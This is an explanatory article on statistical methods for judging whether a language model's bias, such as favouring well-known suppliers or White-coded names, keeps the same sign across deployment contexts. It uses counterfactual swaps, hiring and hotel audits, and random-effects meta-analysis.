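# Estimating whether a model's tendency keeps its sign across deployment contexts

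## What does it mean for a model's tendency to keep its sign?

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to text. People now use these models to make choices with no single right answer, such as which hotel to book, which applicant to interview, or which of two suppliers to buy from. When two options are equally good, a model that favors neither would pick each about half the time. A tendency is a systematic shift from that balance toward one side of a stated comparison. The term describes a regularity in the model's outputs and doesn't imply intent.

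A context is a kind of use, with a given task, group of users, language, wording and answer format. The effect is the size of a tendency in one context, and its sign shows which side the model favours. Suppose a company asks a model to recommend one of two equally good suppliers, one better known than the other. Relative to an even split, the effect is +3 percentage points if the model names the better-known supplier in 53 of every 100 cases, and −3 if it does so in 47.

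A developer who finds a tendency of +3 in one context will want to know whether it is also positive in others. It may be +3 when shoppers chat with the model and −3 when a purchasing department uses it to rank suppliers in bulk. A correction that pushed the model away from well-known names everywhere would then help the shoppers but make the bulk rankings worse.

### A sign needs an orientation

The plus sign in "+3" is a convention. It comes from counting choices of the better-known supplier, and counting choices of the other supplier instead would flip every sign. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, define an effect so that reversing the order of the two conditions reverses its sign. This causes no problems as long as the auditor fixes the orientation once and keeps it in every context.

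Choosing the comparison takes more care. "Favours supplier A" and "favours the first-listed supplier" are different tendencies, but an audit that always lists A first cannot distinguish them. If the auditor lists A first in half the trials, a model that always picks the first option will choose A half the time. The audit will then find no preference for A and the largest possible preference for the first-listed supplier.

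Real models show both kinds of tendency at once. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026), twelve models chose among five fictitious hotels whose ratings, prices, chain membership and list positions were randomised independently. Chain membership lowered a hotel's chance of being recommended by 1.8 points. Being listed second to fifth rather than first lowered it by 2.1 to 3.7 points, and neither effect helps predict the sign of the other.

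Mixing a model's preference with the effect of text order can even change the sign of a result. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines how often models pick model-written texts, and whether they do so more often when the text is their own. For Llama 3.1 70B judging product descriptions, the difference between its own texts and those of other models was −0.195 over all trials, but +0.019, close to zero, among the pairs it decided the same way in both orders. The large negative difference came mostly from the order of the texts.

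Whether a tendency has a consistent sign can depend on exactly what is compared, as a study of brands shows. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the names on one of them. The page ranked 0.44 positions higher under its real brand and product name than under invented ones, and the gain was positive in all four models and all four market sectors. When they compared a more popular real brand with a less popular one on the same page, the difference was only 0.05 positions, which chance could explain. The experiment therefore found a consistent sign for the preference for real over invented brands, but did not establish one for the preference for the better-known of two real brands, which is closer to the supplier example.

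In the first experiment of *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), the model was given one real skincare brand and nine invented ones, all with identical specifications, and it recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

Results are less consistent when the questions are open, with no fixed list of products. Monaco and colleagues found that brands with more Google searches got more mentions in 23 of 24 combinations of engine, sector and search setting, but they counted only brands that the engines mentioned at least once. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) reports that six models frequently left out large, established brands. It finds very limited evidence of a popularity bias, and the pattern varied by product category. These results need not conflict, because the studies measured different things.

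Slough and Tyson call studies harmonised when they make the same comparison and measure the outcome in the same way. They prove that, without harmonisation, two studies can show opposite signs even when the underlying effect keeps its sign, and matching signs even when it doesn't. Counting positive and negative results across "brand bias" papers is therefore weak evidence of whether the bias keeps its sign.

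A statistical test can also discard the sign of an effect. Baig and colleagues predicted that chain membership would raise a hotel's chances, but it lowered them. Their confirmatory test squares the estimate, which removes its sign, and they count the prediction among the ten that their data support.

### Why a small, steady shift matters

Suppose a model makes a million decisions in which each of two suppliers deserves even odds. If its errors are independent, like coin flips, the number of times it chooses the better-known supplier has a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 500. Chance alone will seldom move the total by more than about 1,000. A steady shift of 2 percentage points moves 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 decisions, or 40 standard deviations.

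A steady shift grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the noise from independent errors grows only with the square root. Over 100 decisions the shift amounts to 2 and the noise to 5, so a user who checks a few dozen answers won't notice the shift. The two are equal at 625 decisions, and after that the shift is larger. Monaco and colleagues apply this argument to commerce, warning that minor biases in search engines of global reach can have large market effects, though they measured rankings and mentions rather than sales.

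The figure of 20,000 is correct only if the shift keeps its sign. If the model leaned 2 points one way in half of the million decisions and 2 points the other way in the rest, the expected net movement would be zero, but 10,000 decisions would still have moved in each direction. A supplier that sells through only one of the two channels would face the full 2-point shift.

### Eight contexts and their estimates

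The numbers below are invented. An auditor has measured the supplier tendency in six kinds of conversation with individuals and two kinds of bulk screening. A positive effect means the model recommends the better-known supplier too often.

| Context | Estimate (points) | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation 1 | +4 | +2.04 to +5.96 | 0.00006 |
| Conversation 2 | +3 | +1.04 to +4.96 | 0.003 |
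| Conversation 3 | +3 | +1.04 to +4.96 | 0.003 |
| Conversation 4 | +2 | +0.04 to +3.96 | 0.046 |
| Conversation 5 | +2 | +0.04 to +3.96 | 0.046 |
| Conversation 6 | +1 | −0.96 to +2.96 | 0.32 |
| Screening 1 | −2 | −3.96 to −0.04 | 0.046 |
| Screening 2 | −3 | −4.96 to −1.04 | 0.003 |

Each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, which means that if the auditor repeated the test many times with fresh trials, the estimates would typically miss the true effect by about 1 point. The standard error shrinks with more trials. Here, it takes about 2,500 independent choices to bring it down to 1 point, because √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,500) = 0.01.

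The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. Across many studies, about 95% of such intervals will contain the true effect. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the true effect is zero. For conversation 6 it is 0.32, so an estimate of that size would be unremarkable if the model had no tendency there. This does not show that the model has no tendency there, since the interval also contains +2.9.

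An estimate can have a different sign from the true effect behind it. Slough and Tyson write each estimate as the true effect plus random error, so two studies of the same effect can produce estimates with opposite signs. With a standard error of 1, a true effect of +1 produces a negative estimate (a sign error) 16% of the time. If all eight contexts had a true effect of +1, at least one of the eight estimates would be negative in about three audits out of four. A single negative estimate is therefore weak evidence that the true effect is negative, although an estimate of −3 is much harder to attribute to chance than one of −0.5.

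### Changes of size and changes of sign

Estimated effects of +4 and +1 in two contexts differ in size, while +4 and −3 differ in sign. If the true effects also differ in sign, the tendency reverses between the contexts. Medical statisticians have long separated these cases. White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, call a difference in size a quantitative interaction. They call it a qualitative interaction when a treatment helps one group and is useless or harmful in another. A strict reversal requires the two true effects to lie on opposite sides of zero, so a treatment that is merely useless in one group doesn't qualify.

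Their example is a trial of ultrasound scans for infants with suspected hip problems. Among infants under strong suspicion, 97% received hip treatment without scanning and 68% with it. Among those under moderate suspicion, the shares were 32% and 28%. Measured in percentage points, the two effects of scanning differ by far more than expected by chance (p < 0.001). Measured as ratios, they are 0.71 and 0.86, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). So whether the size of the effect varies between the groups depends on the scale, but both scales show a reduction in each group. White and Elbourne state the general rule that changing the measure can usually remove a quantitative interaction but never a qualitative one.

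The hotel audit contains a case of the same kind. Baig and colleagues converted the effect of chain membership into dollars per night for three types of traveller. It was −16.5 for an environmentally minded couple, −5.3 for a family on a budget and +0.7 (interval −4.0 to +5.5) for a business traveller. The three effects differ significantly, but they don't show a reversal, because the penalty only shrinks to about zero.

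Whether a true effect is +0.1 or −0.1 rarely matters in practice, so the auditor should set a band around zero within which the sign makes no practical difference, and should do so before seeing the results. Baig and colleagues set theirs at ±1.5 points. A hotel's visible replies to guest reviews had an effect of +0.11 points, with an interval from −0.51 to +0.73. That interval is well inside the band, so they could report that the effect is negligible. The interval for chain membership, −2.42 to −1.16, excludes zero but crosses the edge of the band at −1.5, so the effect is clearly negative but may be too small to matter.

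A band of ±1 percentage point might be suitable for the suppliers, but that choice should be justified, because 1 percentage point of a million decisions is 10,000 recommendations. A person who reads one answer and a supplier who depends on all of them could reasonably want different bands.

### The average, most contexts, every context

"The model favours well-known suppliers" can mean three things.

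It can mean that the weighted average effect is positive. The average weights each context's true effect by the share of real use that falls there, called its deployment weight. Anyone who wants to know how much business the model shifts in total needs this average.

The sentence can also mean that the effect is positive in most contexts. This is a claim about the same-sign share, the proportion of contexts whose true effect has a given sign, regardless of size. In its strongest reading, the sentence means that the effect is positive in every context. Slough and Tyson use the term sign-congruent external validity for an effect that has the same sign in every setting, and distinguish it from exact external validity, which also requires the same size.

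A positive effect in every context guarantees a positive average and a positive majority, but neither of those guarantees the other. With equal weights, seven contexts at +1 and one at −10 give a positive majority but an average of about −0.4. Reversing all eight signs gives a positive average but a negative majority.

The average must also be an average of effects measured within each context, because an effect computed from pooled raw counts can have a sign that it has in no single context. This is Simpson's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* illustrates with smoking. Suppose country people smoke more than city people, and city air causes more lung cancer than smoking does. Smokers overall may then have a lower rate of lung cancer than non-smokers, even though smoking raises the risk in both places.

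Philosophers argued over the same ambiguity in the word "cause". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Nancy Cartwright required a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every background context. Brian Skyrms required only that it raise the probability in at least one context and lower it in none. John Dupré objected with a hypothetical rare gene that makes smoking protective. Its discovery would hardly lead anyone to withdraw the statement that smoking causes lung cancer, so he proposed a weighted average across contexts instead. Ellery Eells would call smoking a "mixed cause" in the whole population and a positive cause among people without the gene. The encyclopedia concludes that Dupré and Eells agree about the facts and differ over how to use a word. Likewise, once a model audit reports the effect in each context, disagreement over the label is only about how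 to use a word. But a reader who receives only the label can't tell what the effects were.

In the supplier example, we can't settle the claim about the average from the table alone. Conversations average +2.5 and screenings −2.5, so the sign of the overall average depends on what share of real use is screening.

The majority claim holds only if at least five of the eight true effects are above zero. Six of the estimates are above zero, but the interval for conversation 6 includes zero, and the intervals for conversations 4 and 5 barely exclude it.

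The universal claim requires the true effect to be positive in both kinds of screening. If it holds, the audit's −2 and −3 both have the wrong sign. A weaker version, in the spirit of Skyrms, would allow effects inside the band but none below it. With a band of ±1, the true effects in both kinds of screening would have to be at least −1.

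## How is the direction measured within one context?

Each estimate in the table of eight contexts has to separate the effect of a supplier's name from the effects of everything else in the request. If the better-known supplier also offers the lower price, the model may be recommending it because of the price rather than the name. Auditors address this with a counterfactual swap, in which they run the same prompt twice with only one attribute changed and compare the outputs.

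### The swap, step by step

In conversation 2, which has an estimate of +3, the auditor starts with a base text, which is the full request without the attribute under test. Here, that is a shopper's question and descriptions of two equally good suppliers. One version puts the better-known name in the first description and the lesser-known name in the second. The other version swaps the names and changes no other character. The auditor sends the versions in separate sessions so that one answer can't influence the other.

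The auditor then records whether the model recommended the first description. The paired difference is +1 if the model recommends that description only under the better-known name, −1 if only under the lesser-known name, and 0 if the result is the same both times. If 1,000 base texts give 232 pairs of +1, 172 of −1 and 596 of 0, the mean paired difference is (232 − 172) / 1,000, or 6 percentage points. The better-known name raises a description's chance of being recommended from 47% to 53%, so the lean away from an even split is half the difference, +3 points, as in the table.

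If b of n pairs go one way and c go the other, the standard error of the mean paired difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. Here the standard error is 2 points for the difference and 1 point for the lean. The auditor needed 2,000 answers to reach this precision, while unpaired choices would have taken about 2,500. Pairing takes fewer answers because the swap compares each description with itself, so differences in merit cancel.

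Swapping the names also balances the list order, so a model that always picks the first option produces only zeros. Longer lists need a planned rotation of names across positions. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), five models judged job, loan and medical triage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. When the models ranked disguised sets of four, each racial group appeared equally often in every list position and at every level of application quality.

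In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, the comparison was uneven because the schedule happened to pair weaker applications with Black-coded names, meaning names that readers associate with Black people. Those applications had averaged 2.96 out of 5 under the original instructions, against 3.39 for the ones with White-coded names. The raw results showed a gap of 0.32 points against Black-coded names, which shrank to 0.01 when they compared ratings of the same applications.

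### Repeats and clusters

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. A single answer may therefore be a fluke, so auditors often run each version of a prompt several times. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, had 17 models rate patients' pain and decide on opioids while varying only the patient's race and sex. They collected three to five answers per version and, where the provider allowed it, used the same seed, the number that starts the random draws, for the two versions being compared. A shared seed should make the two answers more alike and the comparison more precise, but it made no real difference in half of the seeded configurations.

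Running the same base text repeatedly makes the estimate for that text more precise but adds no new texts. Suppose the 1,000 supplier pairs came from only 50 base texts, each run 20 times, and that paired differences from the same text had a correlation of 0.2. The variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, and the standard error would rise from 1 point to 2.2. The interval for conversation 2 would then run from −1.3 to +7.3, so the sign of the difference would no longer be clear.

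The remedy is to cluster by base text, averaging the differences within each text and calculating the standard error from the spread of those averages. Young and Matthews did this for their main panel of models. Part of that study used six clinical cases, and six averages have only 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of signs. The smallest possible two-sided p-value was therefore 2/64, or about 0.03, however often they repeated the prompts.

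Each group also needs to be tested with more than one name. When the White male patient was called Greg Baker, one model rated the other groups' pain an average of 0.133 points higher than his. When he was called Todd Walsh, the difference was 0.010. With only one name per group, an effect specific to the name "Greg Baker" would have looked like an effect of race and sex.

### From employers to language models

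Economists used this design on employers first. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned White-coded or Black-coded names. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-coded names and 6.45% of those with Black-coded names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, usually four pairs per job, and found a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

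An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would notice, so both teams varied the résumés and relied on random assignment to even out the differences. Nothing carries over between a language model's separate sessions, so the auditor can give it an identical résumé under both names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with fourteen models. They took 6,006 real US postings for entry-level jobs and built four résumé pairs for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two résumés in a pair differed only in the name. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview, one candidate at a time. They set the temperature to zero, which makes the model pick its most probable answer.

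GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the White-coded candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-coded candidate in 443. In the other 22,628 pairs, both candidates got the same answer, so the difference was zero. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or +2.12 percentage points in favour of White-coded names.

McNemar's test checks whether a gap like this could be due to chance. It uses only the discordant pairs, those with different answers for the two candidates. If the names made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way. Of 1,396 pairs, we would expect 698 to go each way, with a standard deviation of about 19, and 953 is more than 13 standard deviations above that. The test statistic for this comparison is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), where b and c are the numbers of discordant pairs going each way and the −1 is a small correction for working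 with whole counts. Here the result is 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

The test assumes that pairs are independent, but each posting contributed four pairs. Gao and colleagues therefore resampled the 6,006 postings 2,000 times, keeping each posting's pairs together, and recalculated the gap each time. Their 95% interval, +1.82 to +2.43, matches the one from the simple formula, so clustering made almost no difference here.

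Results for eight of the fourteen models follow. Positive gaps favour White-coded names or men.

| Model | Release | "Yes" rate | Only White-coded accepted | Only Black-coded accepted | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
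| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

All thirteen later models have a negative race gap, though for four of them the interval includes zero. Two more, Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, lose significance after a correction for testing fourteen models. The remaining seven gaps are clearly negative, ranging from −0.61 to −3.01 points.

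The gender comparison covered thirteen models, with 48,048 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the remaining two showed no clear gap.

### One model from 2023

Gao and colleagues interpret this as a change between model generations. They think that early models reproduced the pro-White patterns in their training text, and that later rounds of post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from that text, reversed the bias and eventually moved it toward zero.

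The measurements are solid, but the evidence for this history is thin. The older generation consists of a single, unusual model, which accepted 91% of candidates while the others accepted between 13% and 78%. Some audits from that period also didn't find the older sign. Vohra and Ravikiran cite one from 2023 that found favouritism toward women and minorities, and Gao and colleagues themselves cite another from the same year that detected no bias by race or gender, although its résumés weren't matched.

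The final move toward zero fits OpenAI's models, whose gaps went from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14, but it doesn't fit the whole panel. GLM-5.1, the newest of the fourteen models, has the second-largest negative gap. Meta's two Llama models, released four months apart, have gaps of −3.01 and −0.16. They differ in size as well as version, so release date alone can't explain the difference.

Gao and colleagues also report that the race and gender gaps rise and fall together across models, which would fit a common cause in post-training. The published gaps have a correlation of about 0.3, but this drops to about −0.1 without GPT-3.5-turbo, so there is no sign of a link among the later models.

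This study did not vary post-training. A direct test would run the same résumé pairs through one model before and after post-training, or after two different versions of post-training. The audit also used a single prompt template, so it doesn't show whether each model's tendency would keep its sign under other instructions. With a different prompt, Vohra and Ravikiran found no hiring gap that remained after correction, and one of their five models was also among the audit's fourteen.

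The comparison to human employers has a smaller problem. Gao and colleagues say the GPT-3.5-turbo gap is larger than the 1.6 points they attribute to the experiment on 108 companies. Kline and colleagues' headline figure for that experiment is 2.1 points, which makes the two gaps about equal.

The audit shows that changing the model can change the sign even when the task, the prompt and the résumés stay the same. A company that measured +2 on GPT-3.5-turbo and then moved to GPT-4o-mini would have had to measure again.

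### Pairs that go both ways

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the Black-coded candidate in 443 pairs. It doesn't follow that its tendency reverses for 443 résumés, or for certain kinds of job.

Suppose that on every posting a model accepts the White-coded candidate with probability 0.53 and the Black-coded one with probability 0.50, and that the two decisions are independent. It will accept only the White-coded candidate in 0.53 × 0.50 = 26.5% of pairs, and only the Black-coded one in 0.47 × 0.50 = 23.5%. Nearly half of the discordant pairs will then favor the Black-coded candidate, even though the model leans toward the White-coded one on every posting.

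At a temperature of zero, random sampling explains much less of this variation. But the names still changed from pair to pair, and the decision on a candidate close to the model's threshold can change when a few letters do. Researchers can measure this background noise by asking the identical question again. Young and Matthews found that changing the patient's identity altered the answer about as often as repeating the question did, with a typical excess of half a percentage point.

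A balanced count doesn't rule out a reversal either. GPT-oss-120b's discordant pairs split 1,382 to 1,421, and it had twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo. A model with no tendency on any posting could produce that split, and so could a model that leans one way for office jobs and the other way for warehouse jobs. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to choose the groups of jobs beforehand and collect enough pairs to estimate the gap in each group.

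The employer experiments differ in how many applications they sent to each employer. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that employers favoured White-coded applicants in 111 advertisements and Black-coded applicants in 46. They sent at most four résumés per advertisement, so they could not tell how many of the 46 employers would have done the same again. Kline and colleagues aimed for 1,000 applications per company, which let them separate lasting differences between companies from chance. They concluded that some companies favour men and others favour women, even though the average gender gap was close to zero.

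### Names, race and what the swap changes

A name can suggest social class, age or religion as well as race, and a model may respond to any of these. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that they assigned names rather than race. They found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the education of the mothers who had chosen it. Kline and colleagues likewise detected no differences in callback rates between first names within the same race and sex, although family background varies among those names. Both results count against class as the main explanation for employers' behaviour, but they don't carry over to language models, and Vohra and Ravikiran say their own design cannot separate race from class.

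The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann has a more basic objection to résumé experiments, which treat race as something a researcher could switch while leaving the person otherwise identical. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), Kohler-Hausmann argues that this model of discrimination is wrong. Earlier critics had mostly complained that nobody can manipulate a person's race. Kohler-Hausmann adds that "discrimination" both describes an act and judges it. To apply the word to a difference between two callback rates, we also need an account of the social meanings that make up a racial category, and a moral theory of what is fair given those meanings.

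The usual reply is that the experiment changes the perception of race, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view among causal inference researchers. The dispute is over whether the effect of that perception is the same as "disparate treatment", the legal term for treating people differently because of a trait such as race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note that researchers commonly equate the two.

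For a language model, the auditor can limit the claim to how the model responds to the cue. The auditor replaced one string of characters with another, and the share of "yes" answers changed by 2.12 points. That change is an estimate of the model's response, and it doesn't depend on any view of what race is. Calling the response racial discrimination requires a further argument about why it is wrong.

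The objection still limits how far we can generalize the sign. If a model responds partly to the social class that a name suggests, another cue for the same racial group may produce a different gap, even one with the opposite sign. The supplier audit has the same weakness. A well-known name suggests a long record and easy returns, and some shoppers would want the model to take those into account. If the auditor states the record and the returns policy in both descriptions, the name adds less information, and the estimate comes closer to measuring a preference for fame itself.

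### Planted disparities

An audit may find no tendency because its design would hide one. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included each patient's own pain rating in the case description. Two of the four models copied that rating every time, so their differences between groups were exactly zero. Copying would have produced the same zeros even in a model with a strong tendency. The researchers removed the ratings before the main study.

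One safeguard is to plant a disparity of known size and see whether the audit recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four in their triage rankings. The audit measured disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 as 0.48 and 0.19, with intervals well above zero. It measured those of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but both intervals included zero. The controls therefore show that the method detects large disparities, but the ones in dispute were below 0.10. The study also included placebo sets, in which all the names came from one group, so any gap would have been a false alarm.

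The auditor could switch enough randomly chosen recorded answers for conversation 6 to raise the better-known supplier's share by 3 points. The analysis should then give an estimate near +4 instead of +1. With a standard error of 1 point, an audit has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 2.8 points, but only a 17% chance of detecting one of 1 point. If the true effect were +1, we would usually see an unclear result like the one for conversation 6.

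Editing recorded answers tests only the analysis, so it would not have caught the fault in the pain pilot, which was in the prompt. To test the prompt as well, the auditor can give one supplier a real advantage, such as a slightly lower price, and check that the model's choices shift toward that supplier. The auditor knows which way the choices should shift, but not exactly how far.

Both checks should run in both directions, because an audit can be good at detecting a difference of one sign and barely able to detect the other. In the main study by Young and Matthews, 9 of the 17 configurations tested on 50 clinical cases offered the White male patient an opioid at least 95% of the time. In those configurations, another group's rate could have been at most 5 percentage points higher than his, but it could have been far lower.

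## How much does the effect differ between contexts?

The eight estimates of the supplier tendency run from −3 to +4. To find out how much the true effects differ, the auditor has to remove the part of that spread caused by sampling error.

### The random-effects model

The usual method comes from meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from several studies. Here each context takes the place of a study. The random-effects model writes the estimate in context i as

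yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

where μ is the mean of the true effects across contexts, uᵢ is how far the true effect in context i lies from that mean, and eᵢ is the sampling error. The deviations uᵢ have a standard deviation of τ (tau), and eᵢ has a standard deviation equal to the standard error, sᵢ. More trials in a context shrink eᵢ but leave uᵢ as it is.

The statistical model treats the contexts as random draws from a larger population, usually with normally distributed deviations. The eight supplier contexts are not a random sample, so μ and τ describe whatever population they happen to represent.

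The eight estimates have a mean of 1.25 and a variance of 6.2. Each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, so sampling error accounts for 1² = 1 of that variance, which leaves about 5.2 for τ². The true effects therefore have an estimated standard deviation of about 2.3 points.

### Q, τ² and I²

Auditors commonly report three statistics. *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead* (Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2008) gives the formulas below, where k is the number of contexts, wᵢ = 1/sᵢ² is the weight of each estimate, and ȳ is the weighted mean. Negative values of τ² or I² are set to zero.

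| Statistic | Formula | What it answers | Eight contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran's Q | Σwᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)² | Could sampling error alone explain the spread? | 43.5 |
| τ² | (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ) | How much do the true effects vary? | 5.2 |
| I² | (Q − (k − 1)) / Q | What share of the variance in the estimates comes from true differences? | 84% |

If the true effects were all equal, Q would follow a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 = 7 degrees of freedom, so it would average 7 and exceed 14.1 only 5% of the time. A value of 43.5 has a p-value of about 0.0000003, so the supplier tendency clearly differs between contexts. Q doesn't measure how much it differs, so we also need τ, which is in percentage points like the effects.

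Eight contexts give only a rough estimate of τ, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 5.0 points. Meta-analyses in medicine have the same problem. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* cites summaries of the Cochrane Library, a large collection of medical reviews, in which the median number of studies per meta-analysis was between 3 and 7. With so few studies, the Q test is not very informative.

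### A mean that hides seven clear effects

The random-effects model includes the variation between contexts in the standard error of the mean, which here is √((5.2 + 1)/8) ≈ 0.88. The 95% interval for the mean therefore runs from about −0.5 to 3.0 (p = 0.16). An interval based on the t-distribution, which allows for the small number of contexts, is wider, from −0.8 to 3.3.

The mean effect is not significant by the usual standard, but seven of the eight estimates are at least two standard errors from zero. Reporting only the mean and its p-value would suggest that the model has no clear tendency, even though it has one in most of the contexts tested.

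Further trials in the same eight contexts would hardly narrow the interval. Even with no sampling error within each context, the standard error of the mean would be √(5.2/8) ≈ 0.81. If the mean and τ stayed the same, the auditor would need about 16 contexts for the interval to exclude zero.

Leaving τ out gives a standard error of √(1/8) ≈ 0.35 and an interval from 0.6 to 1.9. That interval is correct for the plain average of these eight contexts, but far too narrow for the mean of the population they came from.

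### I² and the sign of the effects

If every estimate were 10 points higher, they would all be positive, running from +7 to +14 with a mean of 11.25. But each would be as far from the mean as before, so Q would still be 43.5, τ² 5.2 and I² 84%. Reversing all eight signs would leave these statistics unchanged too. An I² of 84% is therefore equally compatible with a tendency that reverses between contexts and with one that is strongly positive in all of them.

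I² also depends on the number of trials. When all contexts have the same standard error s, I² is approximately τ²/(τ² + s²), and s² shrinks as trials accumulate. The table below keeps τ at 2.3 points and changes only the number of choices per context. The last column gives the chance that the Q test is significant at the 5% level if the auditor draws eight contexts from a normal distribution with this τ.

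| Choices per context | Standard error (points) | τ (points) | Typical I² | Chance that Q is significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.3 | 17% | 11% |
| 625 | 2 | 2.3 | 57% | 53% |
| 2,500 | 1 | 2.3 | 84% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 95% | over 99% |

An auditor who collected 100 choices per context would usually report low, non-significant heterogeneity, even if the tendency varied just as much as the one in our example.

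Rücker and colleagues showed this with 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. The original trials had an I² of 19% and a non-significant Q (p = 0.095). They then simulated larger trials while keeping the true variation between trials fixed. I² rose to 85% with 16 times the precision and to 96% with 64 times. The estimates of τ² fluctuated but showed no trend with trial size.

The opposite error is more likely in large automated audits, where another thousand prompts cost little. Suppose the true effects are all close to +3 points, with a τ of only 0.1 points. With a million choices per context, the standard error is 0.05 points and I² is about 80%. The Cochrane handbook guidelines quoted by Rücker and colleagues label an I² of 75% to 100% "considerable heterogeneity", although the tendency here is almost identical in every context. *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*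 concludes that such fixed thresholds lack theoretical justification.

Rücker and colleagues recommend judging heterogeneity by τ² and suggest that researchers could decide in advance how much variation would matter. *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* found that only 26% of the meta-analyses it examined reported τ² or τ, so many published results can't be judged this way.

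### Comparing τ with the mean

Whether the effect keeps its sign depends on how large τ is relative to the distance between the mean and zero. Yang, Noble and colleagues discuss this ratio, τ/|μ|, known as the coefficient of variation, in *Measuring biological generality in meta-analysis*. In the supplier example it is 2.3/1.25, or about 1.8. Zero is only about half a standard deviation below the mean, so under the model we should expect both positive and negative true effects. After we add 10 points to every estimate, the ratio drops to 0.2. Zero is then almost five standard deviations below the mean, and a negative effect would be very surprising.

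The ratio becomes unstable when the mean is close to zero. Yang and colleagues calculated it for 512 meta-analyses in ecology and evolution, and the largest value was 106, from a mean effect of 0.03. They therefore also use M = τ/(τ + |μ|), which stays between 0 and 1. M is 0.65 for the suppliers and 0.17 after the shift. Neither measure shows which side of zero the mean is on, so the auditor has to report the mean as well. Uncertainty about the mean also makes both measures uncertain. The interval for the supplier mean includes zero, so the data can't rule out a ratio far above 1.8.

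Across the 512 meta-analyses, I² and the ratio had a rank correlation of only 0.32. The median I² was 91% and the median ratio was 1.8, the same as for our suppliers.

### Effects that share a model or a template

The formulas so far assume that the estimates are independent, but in an audit many estimates come from the same model, prompt template or base texts. Suppose the auditor tests three versions of a model in the eight contexts, and the versions behave so similarly that each produces the same eight estimates. An ordinary random-effects analysis of the 24 numbers gives an interval for the mean from +0.3 to +2.2. The interval now excludes zero, even though the auditor has tested no new contexts.

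A multilevel model prevents this by giving each cluster of related effects its own deviation:

yᵢⱼ = μ + vⱼ + uᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here j is the cluster (the context) and i is an estimate within it. All estimates in a cluster share the deviation vⱼ, while uᵢⱼ is specific to one estimate. *metaSEM*, which describes software for such models, recommends this model when the degree of dependence is unknown. When applied to the 24 estimates, the model attributes all the true variation to differences between contexts and none to differences between versions, and the interval for the mean returns to about −0.5 to 3.0.

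An auditor needs to measure the tendency in each new use if most of the variation lies between contexts, and after each update if most of it lies between versions within a context. Yang and colleagues found that in 47% of their meta-analyses, effects varied less between studies than within them, which a single τ would have hidden. When every version appears in every context, as here, the full model has a term for the version as well as one for the context.

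Sampling errors can also be correlated. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* measured how far messages from 24 language models changed the opinions of US adults, compared with a control group that read no message. If the control group happened to oppose a policy more than average, all 24 models would look more persuasive. The analysis has to include this correlation between the errors eᵢⱼ.

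A multilevel model can't make up for having too few clusters. The supplier audit has only two kinds of use, so the model has to estimate the variance between kinds from a single difference.

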